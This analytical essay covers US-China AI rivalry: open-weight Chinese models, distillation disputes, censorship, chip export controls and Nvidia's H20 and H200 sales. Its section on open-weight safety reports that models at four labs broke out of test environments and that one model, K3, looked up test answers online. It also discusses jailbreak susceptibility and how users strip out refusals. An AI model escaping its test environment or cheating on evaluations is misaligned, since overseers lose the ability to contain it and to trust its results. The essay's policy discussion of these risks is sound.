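Who is winning depends on what you count. American labs had the best models in both July and October, while Chinese labs had the best open-weight models and the most heavily used models on OpenRouter. Many of the people who benefit from the Chinese models are American. About 80% of the companies backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Andreessen co-founded, reportedly run on Chinese open models, according to the notes to Sinica's July episode. If that is even roughly right, Andreessen, who compared DeepSeek to Sputnik, is making money partly with the help of the Chinese models that followed DeepSeek's.

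### Distillation and the American response

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted that K3 appeared to be a very good model, but warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI keeps its best models closed and has an obvious interest in the question, the kind of interest Matsakis told people to look out for. Other American companies responded by competing with open models of their own. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model two days before K3 appeared, and Nvidia was expanding its family of open models.

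The American labs also complain about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. According to Brookings, they want Washington to regulate it. Mallaby said on a CFR podcast that the Trump administration had denounced China for reverse engineering American models. Sinica's notes call the accusations "two-way traffic".

Distillation is an ordinary technique when the model's owner agrees to it. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, then published them. The dispute is about permission and how much of China's progress came from American models. Outsiders will struggle to settle the second question from K3's weights, because weights don't include a record of the training data.

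If the accusations are true, the case for rushing is weaker, because Chinese labs can learn from the outputs of every model an American lab releases to the public. An American lab that moved faster would also speed up its Chinese rivals.

By late July the administration was reportedly considering ways to shut Chinese open-weight models out of the United States. The options included an executive order, powers over supply-chain security, and the Entity List, which restricts what Americans can export to named foreign companies. The discussion on Sinica concluded that none of them suited the problem. The Entity List doesn't because an American who downloads a free file isn't exporting anything. Washington could more easily stop American cloud companies from hosting the models, but those companies' American customers would then have to pay more or use worse models.

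### Censorship

Many people expected censorship to hold Chinese models back. Matsakis gave an early example in her 2023 interview, saying that the authorities had immediately shut down small programs people built to use ChatGPT inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. When Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot that year, observers predicted that censorship would make it struggle against Western products. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) recalls that tests of Ernie confirmed their concerns, but that DeepSeek and others later built models that could compete worldwide.

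This is partly because most companies use the software to write code, summarise documents or answer customers, not to ask about Tiananmen Square. Users who do care about the censorship can often remove it. Meinhardt and colleagues note that several investigations have found this fairly easy to do with an open-weight model.

They still think Chinese state preferences could influence users abroad. Chinese rules affect a model from the time its training data is collected, so its answers on a subject may still be slanted after someone removes its refusal to discuss it. Many people will simply use the developer's own app, which gives them the censored model and puts their data under the control of a Chinese company.

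### Are open weights safe?

Running the model on a trusted computer greatly reduces the risk to data. A hospital could use Qwen without sending patients' records to Alibaba or OpenAI. Researchers can also examine a published model much more closely than one they can reach only through an app, but they can't see everything. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that users might not know what was in a model or whether it would "phone home" with their data. Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system.

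The main danger is misuse. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block users and fix weaknesses. Once a lab publishes the weights, it can't do this for other people's copies, and it can't recall them. Users can also train away a model's refusals, much as they remove its censorship.

The US government's AI testing centre found DeepSeek's models on average 12 times more susceptible than comparable American ones to jailbreaking, or being tricked into ignoring their safeguards. That is a bad result, but better safeguards would mainly prevent casual misuse, because a determined attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

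AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* argues that closed models aren't obviously safer. It compares incidents at four labs in which models broke out of their test environments. The models from the three closed labs caused the real damage, while K3 looked up test answers online. This is a fair point about how labs run their tests, but it is little help in judging what criminals could do with a published model. The same discussion accepts that closing the weights gains time, which has some value when the possible harm is catastrophic.

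The length of the delay depends on how far behind the Chinese labs are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios suggested that K3, released ten weeks later, showed how quickly such a lead could shrink. But Axios cited general benchmarks, and a model that is close to the best at office work can still be far behind at hacking.

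Moonshot has since tried to widen that difference. It removed cybersecurity data from parts of K3.1 Pro's training, and said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a comparable version without the safeguards, China Daily reported. Removing the data should be harder to undo than a refusal, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skills. Still, the gap between the two scores isn't very large, and anyone with enough computing power can train the published model further.

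For now the decision seems to rest largely with the labs. Schneider told ChinaTalk that China hadn't yet turned towards AI safety as Washington had over Mythos. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, he and his colleagues discussed scenarios ranging from Beijing leaving the labs alone to nationalising them. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of an imminent change, but thought a serious accident or a threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open-weight development quickly.

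## Chips, export controls and industrial policy

Three months after the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, Louise Matsakis called the new rules "earth-shattering and much more strict than anyone expected". She said on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that they mattered to a lot of companies, but that millions of Americans didn't think about them every day as they did about TikTok. She thought politicians had put their energy into the app.

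The rules kept the best AI chips out of China. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), they also blocked the machines Chinese companies would need to make such chips, and the components they would need to build those machines. The restrictions on machines may matter more in the long run, because a country that can't make advanced chips has to keep buying them. McGuire (2025), testifying to Congress in favour of stronger controls, said chipmaking equipment makes up 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory.

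### The bridge

In December 2024, a few weeks after she rejoined WIRED, Matsakis posted about a Chinese chip plant under American sanctions that had built a bridge to an unsanctioned one. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had just added 140 names to the Entity List, its export blacklist (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

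Factories make chips on silicon wafers, which go through many steps on different machines. The blacklist treats the two plants as separate, so a supplier can legally deliver a machine to the unsanctioned plant and fill in the paperwork honestly. If wafers can then cross the bridge, the sanctioned plant can use the machine anyway, and the two plants can work as one factory.

American officials can't easily see what happens inside a Chinese factory after a delivery, and a company can set up a new plant or firm faster than officials can investigate it. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to get processor parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 research note from Rhodium Group.

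Banning sales to all of China avoids having to work out which plant will use a product. The December 2024 rules did this for advanced high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Until then, Chinese firms could buy it in massive volumes, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. A similar ban on chipmaking machines would do more damage, since it would also hit factories making ordinary chips, and it would need allies' help. In 2025, Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML were still servicing machines that SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, relied on. McGuire wants Washington to suspend allies' exemptions from US rules until their own restrictions match.

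Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as a unit, so an operator can't get under the limit by splitting one customer's work between connected buildings. That is a sensible response to the kind of evasion Matsakis described, though officials still have to find out who the customers are.

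### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia released the H20 in late 2023 to comply with American limits on chip sales to China. The company cut the chip's processing power, which made it poorly suited to training large AI models. But better memory made it very good for inference, which means running a trained model. Brookings estimates that the H20 earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% and sent Nvidia a letter restricting the chip. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-off, according to Brookings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Donald Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia said the government had assured the company it would get licences.

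Administration officials gave more than one reason for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. He also suggested that Washington had traded the H20 for access to Chinese rare earth magnets, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Officials now said for the first time that the April ban had been a bargaining chip all along.

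Matsakis's complaint that American policies on China often lack a clear purpose also applies to the restrictions on the H20. A government should keep a restriction meant to protect national security for as long as the danger lasts, but it has to be willing to lift one meant as leverage in negotiations.

Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Rhodium had expected plenty of Chinese demand, because Nvidia's software was much easier to use than Huawei's, but had warned that the government might intervene. China already had energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new H20 installations. Lutnick's talk of addiction must have helped the officials who wanted Chinese companies to stop relying on American chips.

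### The H200 and Chinese-made chips

In December 2025 Trump tried again with a better chip, saying Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is good enough to train advanced models but older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but none had bought any H200s by mid-May 2026.

Small numbers of H200 chips eventually reached China. In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have American approval for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that several big internet companies had since received about 10,000 chips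 each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong.

On 17 November Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Huang's resignation the week before, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's family to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

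The sales figure looks too low for the stockpile. At $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, yet an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales, or many of them may have come from other sellers. The 600,000 figure also comes from two unnamed people.

The server price had roughly tripled in a year, so Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. But we can't judge from the price how well the American controls work, because Beijing is also restricting supply. Chinese officials reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s for training and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

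Those processors are improving, but there may not be enough of them. Internal US government estimates put Huawei's output of its Ascend AI chips at 200,000 in 2025, while others expected 700,000 or more, counting the parts it had obtained from TSMC. Nvidia had shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell chips by July 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck, which suggests that the December 2024 restriction targeted the right product. In November 2026 Reuters was still reporting that Chinese chips couldn't match the H200.

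Huawei says that by 2031 it will match TSMC's future 1.4-nanometre chips by stacking chips. Its relationship with its customers Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent is awkward because it competes with them in cloud computing. Some of them are designing their own chips to avoid depending on it.

Brookings said in June that American companies had "exactly zero" share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position. That figure was soon out of date. Besides the H200 sales, Chinese companies ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The prediction that Nvidia would not regain its old position has held up better.

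### Do the controls work?

The main argument for the controls is that they preserve an American lead in computing power. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) described how Chinese companies were evading the rules, but argued that computing power was the only major ingredient of advanced AI that the United States could stop from spreading. Brookings opposes tighter controls but accepts that a shortage of computing power has kept Chinese models months behind. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 was weaker evidence against the policy than it seemed, because the company had trained its model on Nvidia chips that Chinese firms could no longer legally buy.

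Opponents say the controls push China to make its own chips sooner. After Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, the company developed its own, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Rhodium writes that the October 2022 rules "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Chinese AI developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while they could count on getting Nvidia chips.

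But Beijing might eventually have pushed Nvidia out even without US export controls. Brookings compares the chip policy to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of domestic payments from the early 2000s while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard didn't process its first domestic transaction until 2024. China built UnionPay without an American embargo forcing it to. The export controls probably sped up the work on chips, but nobody can say by how many years.

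Trump's alternative was to sell China chips about as good as the ones it could make itself, and better ones as Huawei improved. Rhodium pointed out that this gives Beijing an extra reason to support Huawei, because a better Chinese chip also gets it a better American one. Selling chips while restricting the machines that make them is more coherent, since China would get computing power now but would still find it hard to replace Nvidia.

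The value of a temporary lead depends partly on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between the two countries. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Brookings quotes, said Biden's final chip rules seemed designed for a world in which that happens within three to five years. If it does, holding China back may be worthwhile even if it makes Huawei stronger in the 2030s. Being a few months behind matters much less if what counts is how widely businesses use AI. But China would still need an enormous number of chips to run the models, so restrictions on inference chips could also slow adoption.

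Washington got little of the benefit of either approach with the H20. China had already bought hundreds of thousands of the chips, and the sudden ban gave Beijing good reason to think that Washington might cut off the next chip too.

### Blocking platforms to build an industry

In 2023, Paris Marx asked Matsakis about protectionism more broadly. He said China's blocking of American internet companies seemed similar to the tariffs Japan and South Korea had used to keep out foreign products while they built successful car and technology industries. He could see why other countries might want an alternative to Google, Amazon and Facebook.

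Matsakis found the idea appealing but thought bans were the wrong way to pursue it. In her view, local companies could win by understanding their users better. She cited a story by her friend Vittoria Elliott about Cambodians who sent voice notes on Facebook Messenger because typing in their language was so hard. A Cambodian company could have made a better keyboard, or an app built around voice notes. She also suggested regulating advertising on foreign platforms.

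She distinguished a tariff on physical goods from a ban on a website that people could open anywhere. In "99.9% of cases", she said, a government that bans a website mainly wants censorship, and the economic argument is political rhetoric. Some authoritarian governments don't bother with local competitors and instead make foreign platforms employ people in the country, so that they can arrest those employees if the platform lets a dissident keep talking.

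The 99.9% is not a measurement. Her answer is mostly about why governments ban platforms, while Marx was asking what the bans achieve. A government can block Facebook to silence its critics and still leave a large market to local companies. Matsakis accepted that Beijing was proud of the companies that had grown behind its firewall and of the jobs they provided. UnionPay is a good example for Marx because protection worked in an industry where censorship wasn't the aim.

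That doesn't make a ban a good choice for other countries. China has 1.4 billion people, so a company can become enormous there before it has to compete with a foreign rival. Cambodia's market is too small for that, and its people would lose Messenger while they waited for something better. Matsakis is more convincing when she says that a ban also gives a government more control over what people can say, whatever it does for the economy.

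### Chinese founders in America

The Biden administration was also considering limits on investment. Matsakis had reported that one option would restrict investment in companies founded by Chinese nationals, which she called really dangerous. She wanted a Chinese student to be able to earn a doctorate in computer science in the United States and start an AI company there, which would be difficult if investors had to avoid companies with Chinese founders.

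She said, without giving figures, that the number of Chinese students who wanted to come was already falling and that some preferred Canada, Britain or elsewhere in Europe. The proposal she described was still under discussion.

Her objection is persuasive even if you support the chip controls. The controls are meant to keep advanced technology out of China, and a founder who can't raise money in California may take her knowledge back to Beijing. If officials are worried about who controls a company or where its technology goes, investigating those things directly would tell them more than the founder's citizenship does.

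### The tech crackdown

From late 2020 China imposed restrictions on its technology industry, affecting online finance, gaming, private tutoring and delivery work. Western media often called these a single "tech crackdown", but Matsakis thought they were hard to generalise about because they had different goals. The tutoring rules were partly meant to make education fairer and cheaper so that people would have more children, while the courier protections were about working conditions.

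She also saw a power struggle between the government and an older generation of big technology companies, which had long been "much more loyal to capitalism than they were to the party". She was curious about China's attempt to regulate algorithms, and said it was unclear how the rules would work but that other countries might learn from them.

Marx suggested that another aim was to shift attention from consumer apps towards manufacturing and research. That fits what Beijing has since done with chips. Alibaba and ByteDance would have bought more H200s to improve their models, but the government held them back to help companies like Huawei. The policies may have had different goals, as Matsakis said, but the government could impose all of them on some of the country's richest companies. She doubted that anything so sweeping could have happened in the United States.
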